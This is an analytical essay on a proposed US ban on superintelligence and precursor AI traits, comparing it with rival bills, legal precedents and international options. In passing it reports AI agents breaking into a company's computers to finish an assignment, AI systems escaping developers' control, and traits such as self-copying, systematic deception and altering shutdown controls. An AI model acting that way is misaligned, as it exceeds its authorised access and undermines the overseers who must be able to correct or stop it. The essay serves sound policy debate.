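The Constitution's ban on retroactive, or ex post facto, punishment would probably not protect someone who kept a forbidden model after the law took effect. The closest precedent is *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Georgia banned the possession of liquor in 1917, and a sheriff seized alcohol that Samuels had lawfully bought for his household before the ban. The Supreme Court rejected his ex post facto argument because the law punished him only for keeping the liquor after the ban. It also held that the state did not have to pay him for it. The same reasoning would apply to model weights on a hard drive, although a company that had spent billions of dollars on a model would surely sue for compensation.

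The law does give people some time to get rid of what they own. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act only if the person was aware of having the thing for long enough to have been able to give it up. Regulators sometimes set a definite period. When the federal government reclassified bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, as machine guns in December 2018, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. (The Supreme Court threw out that rule in 2024, for reasons unrelated to the deadline.)

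S. 5493 sets no period for compliance, so juries would have to decide whether someone had taken too long. A hobbyist can delete a downloaded model in a minute, but a lab might have copies in data centres in several states, and hospitals might depend on its model. The lab's lawyers would have to decide whether to shut the service down on the day the president signed the bill.

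## Should a law ban AI for what it could do, before it does harm?

A lab in that position could face prosecution without having hurt anyone. Reason's general objection is to this kind of law, so redrafting S. 5493 would not answer it.

### The case for waiting

The best-known statement of the principle behind this criticism is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and that they may otherwise do as they like, even if their neighbours think them foolish. A programmer who keeps a powerful model on a hard drive has harmed nobody, and if she later uses it to rob a bank, prosecutors can charge her with the robbery.

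Mill's harm principle lets the state use its power to "prevent" harm, so it permits some laws that act before anyone is hurt. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even when the driver gets home safely. Robert Nozick, probably the most influential libertarian philosopher, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society may forbid activities that put other people at too much risk. But he said it must compensate the people the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive and has to pay for taxis. Under the Supreme Court's old precedent on liquor bans, the owner of a forbidden AI model would probably get no compensation. A consistent libertarian could therefore accept a ban on superintelligence in principle and still object to Sanders' proposal.

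Policy debates are usually about who bears the burden of proof. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended "permissionless innovation" as the default in a 2014 book of that name. Under this default, a new technology is legal unless its critics can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and the government deals with lesser problems as they arise. His main reason is that nobody can foresee most uses of an invention, so a policy built around the worst cases also prevents the best ones. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer called the American approach to computing and online commerce one of the great policy successes of our lifetimes and said that "fear-based" rules had wrecked Europe's digital industry. Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference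 is due to regulation.

Forecasts of danger often turn out wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create a new disease. The feared epidemics never came, and by 1982 diabetics were using human insulin made with the technique.

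The DNA case also helps the other side, though, because it is a good precedent for a temporary pause, even if it is a poor one for a ban with no end date. The biologists did stop, and they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules. The government issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them as the evidence came in. Being wrong delayed one part of biology by a few years.

Precaution can do harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, made this argument on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the direst risks "remain speculative", and that a ban would give up medical and scientific advances "based largely on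 predictions about what AI might become". He wanted safety research to proceed alongside more capable systems. In March, Reason (2026) had made a similar complaint about an earlier Sanders bill that would have stopped data centres from being built. It said Sanders worried about the costs of innovation but ignored "the tremendous costs of the stagnation he proposes".

Castro was responding to the one-page summary and wrote about the loss of future advances. If the precursor ban covers models that people already use, the bill would also take away current benefits, which would make the objection stronger than ITIF knew.

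Some versions of the argument are much weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, an April opinion piece about the data centre bill, says that every major technology has caused the same fear, and that the car left few blacksmiths but made the country richer. That is a fair reply to worries about jobs, but it has little to do with losing control of AI. An AI has broken into another company's computers to finish an assignment, and cars posed no such risk.

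### Why the sponsors don't want to wait

Punishing people after they cause harm deters them only if the punishment can be large enough. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that making people pay for the damage they cause works well when they know more about the risk than a regulator would, but badly when the damage exceeds everything they own or victims cannot trace it to them.

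Sanders and Casar fear mass deaths. Sanders' office warned that AI-designed bioweapons might kill tens of millions of people. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life saved at around $13 million. At that rate, ten million deaths would be a loss of $130 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Bankruptcy would limit what the responsible company paid to a small fraction of the damage, and if everyone died there would be no trial, so its executives would have too little reason to be careful.

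Criminal law has another gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission. When AI agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's did in July, there may be no person with that intent. Victims could still sue OpenAI for negligence, but anyone who wants the law to simply punish the harm has to explain whom it would punish and for what state of mind.

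Shavell's point about knowledge normally favours waiting, because a company understands its own product better than officials do. The sponsors answer that AI companies don't understand theirs. Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, according to Roll Call. He has quoted the industry to support this argument for some time. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the March bill, opens with warnings from AI executives, including Elon Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

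Developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did, because they train its behaviour into billions of numbers instead of writing it line by line. That weakens the usual reason for leaving decisions to the company, which is that it understands its product best. But a new federal department might not understand the models any better, and it would probably have to hire people from the same companies.

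The sponsors also say that the companies have already accepted the principle. In their September announcement, they point out that Meta promised in 2025 to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. None of these promises required the system to have hurt anyone first. The sponsors complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to act on its promise. OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra in August, but it released the model on the day they made the complaint. A company that stops while its rivals carry on loses customers to them, and a law that binds all of them removes that problem, at least within one country.

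Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments, based on how much risk they are willing to take, "is not how this works in any other industry". This is only a slight exaggeration. Airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design, and nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence. Carmakers certify their own cars, but to government safety standards.

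Drug regulation shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of such a system. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects because their mothers had taken it, but very few of them were American. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, an economist, calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the law caused.

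These comparisons support the bill's requirement that companies get approval before they deploy an advanced system, but not its precursor ban. A drug company may invent a compound, store it and test it on animals without FDA approval to sell it, and may test it on people under supervision. Its staff don't face prison just because a stored compound turns out to be toxic. The precursor ban would make it illegal for a developer to keep a model with a forbidden trait, even to study it.

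### How much weight the endorsers carry

The support of the AI company employees who signed on to the bill may carry weight, because they know the technology and would probably lose money if it passed. Fortune quotes two of them, but both discuss only superintelligence, and neither defends a ban on models that can hack or speed up research. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind said that a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", which is a more cautious claim than the bill makes, because the bill's ban is permanent. The few employees who signed are also weak evidence of what the thousands of other people at these companies think.

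The sponsors can point to much broader support for the general idea. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

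But someone could sign the statement and oppose S. 5493. The statement's prohibition ends when its two conditions are met, whereas the bill's would last until Congress repealed it. The statement also describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than the bill's standard of most tasks, and it doesn't mention precursors.

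Whether a ban has an end date matters more than it may seem to. Suppose, to make the arithmetic easy, that doing without superintelligence costs a million lives a year in medical advances that arrive late. Suppose also that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill all eight billion people. Counting only lives, a ban is worthwhile if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × 8 billion > 1 million × years of delay

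If a ten-year ban led to 10 million deaths, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. A thousand-year ban that led to a billion deaths would have to lower it by more than 12.5 points. These death tolls are invented, and the comparison ignores future generations and the possibility that AI would prevent another disaster. Still, someone who thinks the danger is real but modest could reasonably want a long pause and reject a permanent ban, which is roughly Marcus's position.

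With eight billion lives at stake, the same arithmetic seems to justify a ban in response to almost any story about the end of the world. A ban therefore needs evidence to support the estimated probability of disaster. In 2008 two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that for billions of years cosmic rays have hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, without destroying it.

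Nobody has built a superintelligence, so evidence of that kind is hard to find, and the closest substitute is expert opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question, most of those invited did not reply, and knowing how to build a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Still, no comparable group of physicists gave the black hole a probability close to 5%. ITIF is right to call the risk from AI speculative, but a speculative risk can still be large, and most of the people best placed to dismiss this one have not done so.

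### Things that US law already bans for what they can do

Congress has often made it a crime to own something dangerous, whether or not the owner has used it.

| Thing | Forbidden acts | Lawful exceptions | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Making, acquiring, transferring, possessing | Work authorised by the health secretary | 25 years to life |
| Other biological agents and toxins | Possessing a type or quantity without a peaceful justification | Protective, research and other peaceful purposes | Up to 10 years |
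| Machine guns | Possessing or transferring | Government use; guns lawfully owned before the 1986 ban | Up to 10 years |
| Devices useful mainly for secret eavesdropping | Making, possessing, selling | Telephone companies and government work | Up to 5 years |
| AI with a precursor trait, under S. 5493 | Developing, possessing, funding, deploying | None reported | Up to 20 years in some cases |

Schlangen's charge is therefore not enough to condemn a law. Someone who keeps a vial of smallpox in a freezer has harmed nobody, but hardly anyone thinks the police should wait for harm before acting. If the only objection to S. 5493 were that it bans things for what they could do, the same objection would apply to the law against possessing smallpox.

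The existing laws ban things that have fewer good uses than the AI the bill would ban. Smallpox has almost no use outside a few research laboratories. Machine guns can entertain people at a shooting range, but a country can do without them. A frontier model that can help someone attack a water company can also translate a letter or find a bug in a hospital's booking system.

Mill discussed this problem with the example of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, Mill wrote, it would be right to prohibit its manufacture and sale. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. Mill preferred to have sellers label the bottle and record who bought it, how much and why. The government could then investigate a murder more easily, and honest buyers could still buy it.

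American courts draw a similar line when they decide how much a defendant must have known. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court let prosecutors convict people for having unregistered hand grenades without proving that they knew the grenades were unregistered. It reasoned that nobody would be surprised to learn that owning hand grenades is not innocent. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court required proof that the defendant knew his altered rifle could fire automatically, partly because so many Americans lawfully own ordinary rifles. An AI model that people use for homework is much more like the rifle than the grenades, which is another reason to worry about applying a recklessness standard to people who merely possess such a model.

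An exception for peaceful purposes, like the one in the law on biological agents, would exempt most of the people the sponsors want to stop. It would let the hospital keep using a model with a precursor trait to summarise patient records, but it would also protect the labs. A company that automates its own research wants to make a better product, perhaps one that cures diseases, and has no hostile purpose. A test based on the owner's purpose suits germs better because most of the danger there comes from people who mean harm, whereas the sponsors fear an accident caused by people who mean well.

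Licensing fits the problem better than a ban. Laboratories that work with anthrax have to register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections, which lets researchers study a deadly organism while restricting who can keep it. The bill's charters and approvals are also a licensing system, but they apparently don't exempt anyone from the precursor ban.

### Where to draw the line

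The sponsors could have banned only superintelligence itself, but bans like that tend to fail. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, explained why in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, which she posted on LessWrong in September 2025, a year before the bill. Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as any that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez replied that nobody can enforce a rule that refers only to the final outcome until the damage is done, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

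The bill's definition of superintelligence is somewhat better than the ones she had in mind because it refers to a system's capabilities, so a court would not have to wait for the catastrophe. The court would still need a system that had those capabilities, or persuasive evidence that an unfinished one was about to acquire them. If the sponsors are right that people could not control a superintelligence, a court order issued after it exists may come too late.

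Congress could instead punish anyone who tries to build a superintelligence. That might work against companies that announce superintelligence as their goal, as several have. But their lawyers would tell them to stop announcing it, and they could then continue the same research and call the product an assistant. The law would also miss a lab that built a superintelligence without intending to.

Hernandez proposes banning earlier warning signs and defining them precisely. She points out that other laws already do this. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export law punishes companies for supplying restricted software without a licence. For AI, she suggests, as illustrations, the abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. She also expected politicians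 left to themselves to choose a limit on computing power and back it with fines that companies could treat as a business expense.

S. 5493 follows Hernandez's advice more closely than she expected any law to. It bans certain abilities as well as limiting compute, it applies to development inside a company, and its penalties are ones a company could not dismiss as a business expense. But it uses the phrase "greatly accelerate" where Hernandez wants precise thresholds like those for nuclear weapons. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

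But her nuclear examples prove less than she thinks, because those numbers don't define what is banned. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how closely to inspect, and many countries lawfully own far more than 8 kilograms of plutonium. The missile figures come from export guidelines that governments follow voluntarily. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using a precise threshold to trigger inspections more than using one to make possession a crime.

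Even a precisely defined ban would forbid useful systems. Suppose AI develops in ten generations, and only the tenth could escape human control. If Congress bans a trait that first appears in the fourth, it outlaws six generations of harmless and increasingly valuable systems to stop the tenth. If it bans a trait that first appears in the ninth, people lose only one harmless generation, but regulators have to notice the trait and act before the tenth arrives, which might be only weeks later when AI is doing much of the research. Nobody knows how many generations there will be or which traits will appear in each, so legislators cannot calculate where best to draw the line.

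People who think the danger is close still have a reason to prefer an early ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its proposal would hold back superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but that better AI or new methods of building it could make the agreement less effective. Each year of waiting may make restrictions harder to enforce. Thierer's opposite advice, to let problems appear and then fix them, assumes that people will still be able to fix the first serious problem after it appears.

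Any ban that could prevent an irreversible disaster has to apply before a system has caused one. Schlangen's general charge would be true of every such law, including a well-written one, so it is not enough by itself to reject this one. It does require the sponsors to show, for each trait on the list, that the danger is serious and closely connected to that trait, and that people could manage without the systems that have it.

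A ban could come close to being justified for AI that can design weapons, because the harm would be enormous and few people have a lawful need for the help. AI agents have already broken into companies, so the harm from hacking is no longer hypothetical, but the people who defend networks need the same skill. A ban on AI that can speed up AI research, Schlangen's main example, is the hardest to justify, because speeding up research injures nobody and the reason to forbid it is a forecast about what later systems will do.

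## Could the bill pass, and would a narrower one escape the criticism?

The narrower bill that Casar now wants is also about AI that speeds up AI research. S. 5493 in its present form has only weeks left, and the next Congress is more likely to debate the narrower bill.

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Press accounts mention no hearing or vote on S. 5493 since September, and they name no sponsors other than Sanders and Casar. To try again, the two would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and start from the beginning. They would lose little by doing so, because the bill has made no progress, and they could rewrite the parts that Schlangen attacked.

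### The votes in the next Congress

In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Fortune reported that the bill faced "long odds". Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Miller's *Balance of power latest* (2026). An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, with some races still undecided. The 53 include Sanders and one other independent.

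With those numbers, the House could pass the bill without any Republicans if no more than two Democrats voted against it. The Senate would be harder. Ending debate on most bills there takes 60 votes, so at least seven Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Democrats could abolish that rule by a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require votes from at least 70 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators.

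President Trump would almost certainly veto S. 5493. The week the sponsors released the full text, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported, and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. He also said he would start calling AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", so he and the sponsors mean different things by the term.

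Trump's tone softened a little in November. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, the day Schlangen's article appeared, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His position might leave room for a modest law, but hardly for a permanent ban with prison terms. Unless a disaster changes his mind, a bill like S. 5493 will probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029.

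Until then, the bill mainly serves its sponsors as a statement of what progressives want. Fortune noted that possible 2028 candidates were already competing on the issue. Within a week of the bill's release, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order speeding up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

### Would a ban help China?

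Trump's condition about China raises an objection that applies however well Congress drafts the bill. If American labs stop and Chinese labs carry on, someone will still build superintelligence, somewhat later and beyond the reach of American law. Americans would then bear all the ban's drawbacks and get little of the safety. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so Chinese labs could easily catch up during a pause that lasts until a new department is fully staffed.

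Some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept much of this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Yet MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* warns that building it anywhere on Earth "threatens everyone" and that restraining only American developers is not enough.

In response, the sponsors would require the new department to seek international agreements, and the summary by Sanders and Casar also promises export controls and coordination with allies. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits directly with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington when the bill's full text came out.

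Export controls can slow Chinese labs by denying them the best chips, but they have not stopped those labs from building strong models. An agreement with China would do more. S. 5493 would halt American development whether or not China agreed to one, so Beijing would get the main thing it might have bargained for without giving anything in return. The sponsors could keep some bargaining power by making the ban, or at least its permanence, depend on a matching commitment from China.

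MIRI reasonably argues that passing a domestic law first would show that the US government was serious about regulating AI, which could become a foundation for international coordination. The United States does need its own inspectors and rules before it can make a promise that China can check, but it can put both in place without first stopping its labs.

The objection is also weaker if the sponsors are right about the danger. Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" depends on the winner staying in control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building it first is no better than building it second, and the United States and China have a strong reason to agree that neither should build it. This removes the main reason for racing, although it does not make a one-sided ban effective.

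Several people who share the sponsors' fear, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, therefore want to start with a deal with China. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That is a much smaller request than a joint ban on superintelligence, and China would find it easier to accept.

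### What Casar said about a narrower bill

Casar has described the "skinny bill" only briefly. In the NPR podcast passage that Reason links to, Casar said that "until we have better control on the situation", the country could not allow RSI "to go unabated". The limit would therefore be temporary, unlike the ban in S. 5493. It might also be less than a ban, because slowing or supervising RSI would keep it from going unabated. A few days earlier, however, Casar had called unambiguously for a ban, posting "Ban RSI" on X.

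Since Casar pointed to S. 5493 when asked how the ban would work, the obvious way to draft the narrower bill is to copy the first precursor trait, RSI, and leave out the other five. One important benefit for the labs is that this would omit the hacking trait, which is the easiest to prosecute because today's models clearly have it. Companies that use AI to test their own security and owners of chatbots that can pass for a person would also have nothing to fear from the bill.

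But the shorter bill would copy the trait on which Schlangen's article mainly relies, so it could contain the same mistake. Courts would still have to decide what "automate" and "greatly accelerate" mean, and the better evidence that today's models greatly accelerate AI research would still count against the labs. If the bill also copied the ban on possession, the hospital that uses a coding model to summarise patient records would still be breaking the law.

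Casar could avoid most of this by banning an activity instead of a kind of system. Suppose two companies have identical copies of a model that can run AI experiments. The first uses it to write accounting software. The second leaves it running for a month to design, train and test its successor, and nobody looks at the results until the end. Under S. 5493, both companies possess a system with the forbidden capacity. A ban on letting AI develop its successor without human supervision would apply only to the second company, the only one doing what Casar fears.

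Such a ban would have to define supervision. If the law required only that a person approve each new training run, the second company could hire someone to approve every run without reviewing it. If it required a person to understand every step, it might prohibit much of the work that labs do now, because researchers already rely on more AI-written code than they can read closely. The ban would replace the hard question in S. 5493, how much acceleration is too much, with the question of how much human involvement is enough. That question is still difficult, but a company can control how it supervises a model more easily than it can control what the model is able to do.

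The narrower bill might also face a stronger version of the China objection. It would cost the American economy much less than S. 5493, since companies could keep selling and using their existing models. But if RSI is as powerful as its critics believe, the United States would be giving up the advantage most likely to decide a race with China.

### Khanna's rival bill

Six weeks before Casar's interview, Khanna gave CNBC the summary of a bill with the same aim. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that "on their own" alter their basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Developers could resume such work only after the government had set up safeguards and a new agency had given its approval.

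That agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, with independent auditors working inside every frontier lab and reporting directly to it. Khanna said the bill drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, and not on requests from AI executives. Stan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the developers the agency would concentrate on. If that list is complete, it excludes hobbyists using downloaded models, but it also excludes Meta, one of the companies that admitted their AI had escaped control.

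The criminal provisions in Khanna's bill are much better targeted than those of S. 5493. Employees would face penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Under S. 5493, the executive with one inconclusive test of how much her model speeds up research has to guess what a jury will later decide about the model, whereas under Khanna's bill she only needs to check before release that she has a licence. The agency would judge the model in advance, and a mistake at that stage would lead to a refused application rather than a prison sentence.

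Khanna's bill would also make companies buy extensive liability insurance before releasing models. That partly addresses the problem that a company can cause more damage than it can pay for, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier model before anyone was hurt. Insurance would work for harms like a hacked hospital or a stolen database, but no insurer could pay for millions of deaths, so it does little about the disasters the bill's supporters fear most.

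Stan's account does not define recursive self-improvement. The words "on their own" might limit the ban to models that improve themselves without human help, which no current system is known to do. If those words apply only to changes in objectives and controls, a court would have to decide how much human help a model can get and still count as improving itself, which is close to the problem Schlangen found in S. 5493. Either way, the licensing rules would cover today's frontier models, but a company can apply for a licence, whereas S. 5493 gives it no apparent way to keep a model with a forbidden trait.

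### Bills that require reports and tests

Other members of Congress want to find out how far automated AI research has gone before they restrict it. A month after OpenAI's agents broke out, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the House. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems can develop new models on their own.

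*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes two further provisions. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Federal tests would have to measure a model's ability to do AI R&D autonomously before its release.

Schlangen's criticism barely applies to this bill, because an imprecise definition of automated research does little harm when the worst result is a government report. The bill may instead be too easy to avoid. It applies to labs that have testing agreements with the government, it grants a power to request figures but not to demand them, and its sponsors mention no penalty. A lab that did not want to disclose its progress might refuse the request or never sign an agreement.

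Many people in the industry want the tools for this kind of monitoring. The sponsors present the bill as a response to a statement from July, *Pacing the Frontier*. Over 1,300 people who work at the top AI labs have signed it, and some of them are chief executives or chief scientists. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request has far more support inside the companies than S. 5493 does, but it is a much smaller step.

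S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), goes further. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar them from releasing such a system unless they complied. The department would test models in secret against expert attackers and give each company a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

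The trigger is clearer than a precursor trait because it depends on a model's training compute. Today's largest models probably exceed the 10^26 threshold, so the bill would cover some systems already in use. Their owners would have to submit them for testing but would not have to destroy them.

The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system. A lab could therefore use an untested model to design its successor without breaking the rule against deployment, although it would still have to join the programme and hand over information on request. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, and S. 5493 closes it by covering internal use.

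S. 2938 would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day and no prison term. At the minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, or about 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a much larger fine, but a company that expected the minimum might pay it rather than comply.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the mildest of the bills. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on the same day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards and guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that these would be voluntary, so none of Schlangen's objections to S. 5493 would apply. But they would not restrict the research Casar is worried about, because they cover only how organisations deploy agents.

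All three of these bills have sponsors from both parties, which supports Casar's hope of attracting some Republicans. They are weaker evidence that Republicans would vote for a ban, since none of them contains one. A Republican sponsor also doesn't guarantee that a bill will advance. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and only one of the committee's 28 members has cosponsored it. A narrower measure could still become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely veto.

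### Proposals outside Congress

A ban in another country would not need Trump's signature. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that British legislators have their own bill to ban superintelligent AI. That bill would matter beyond Britain because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. A strictly defined ban on superintelligence would not cover today's AI, but a loose definition can easily cover systems that only match people, as the first summary of S. 5493 shows.

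In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a state senator introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. According to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, and plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency. The moratorium is closer to Casar's idea than S. 5493 is, and it would need an equally careful definition of self-improvement.

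The most detailed alternative comes from Anthropic, a company that S. 5493 would restrict. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI, partly because it had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

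The speed limit would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Dario Amodei's offer to slow down is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability,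 so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days at most.

The real delay would be smaller, because a lab can keep using its previous model during the wait and loses only the extra speed of the new one:

Delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait delays the lab by about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait by 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more when the improvements are large, which is when people who fear RSI would most want a delay. But even the longest wait in Amodei's range would delay a lab by less than 90 days per generation, so Häggström is right that it could not prevent RSI.

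The speed limit answers Schlangen's criticism well. It would not make any model illegal to own, sell or use for ordinary work. A company would know when it had finished training a model and could count the days from then. It is unclear which models "advance the frontier" and which research aims to improve capabilities, since an engineer who fixes a bug in the training software may be helping both a safety project and the next model. A mistake about that would be a poor reason to imprison someone, and Amodei's proposal could rely on fines or the loss of a licence instead.

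Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A short waiting period that binds every lab would disrupt its business much less than a ban, and could help it resist demands for a ban. That interest is a reason to check whether the wait is long enough, as Häggström does, but it does not make a waiting period a bad idea.

### Which objections survive

| Proposal | Does it define its trigger? | Would it cover systems in use today? | Crime, licence or report? |
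|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, ban on precursor traits | Partly; it lists six traits but sets no amounts | Yes | Crime, with up to 20 years in prison in some cases |
| Casar's narrower bill | Not yet | Probably, if it copies the AI R&D trait | Undecided |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Not in the reported summary | Yes for licensing; unclear for the ban | Licence, with crimes for knowing violations |
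| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | It measures automated research and sets no limit | Yes, at labs that work with federal evaluators | Report |
| S. 2938 | Yes, by training compute | Yes, the largest models | Compulsory testing, with fines |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | It covers AI agents in general | Yes | Voluntary guidance |
| UK bill | Depends on its definition of superintelligence | Not if the definition is strict | Ban |
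| Amodei's speed limit | Loosely; a model that advances the frontier | No, except for the newest models | Waiting period |

Schlangen's objection to punishing recklessness is the easiest to avoid. S. 5493 is the only American bill known to allow prison sentences for a reckless mistake about what a model can do. Khanna's bill also has criminal penalties, but they apply to acts that a person can recognise as forbidden. Casar could copy that approach without weakening the limit on RSI.

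The complaint that the law would cover AI already in use applies to most of the proposals in the table, but it matters only when the consequence is severe. Most owners of a frontier model would object less to a federal test than to an order to destroy the model. Schlangen's joke about saving humanity with a new Cabinet department would still apply in part to Khanna's bill, which creates an agency, but not to the monitoring bill, which adds to the duties of an existing one.

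Schlangen's general objection, that the law would restrict AI for what it could do, applies to every proposal with a binding duty, but its strength depends on the duty. Waiting 90 days to use a model for one purpose is a much smaller burden than never being allowed to own it. Removing the prison terms would not satisfy Reason, which attacked S. 2938 in 2025 even though that bill carries only fines.

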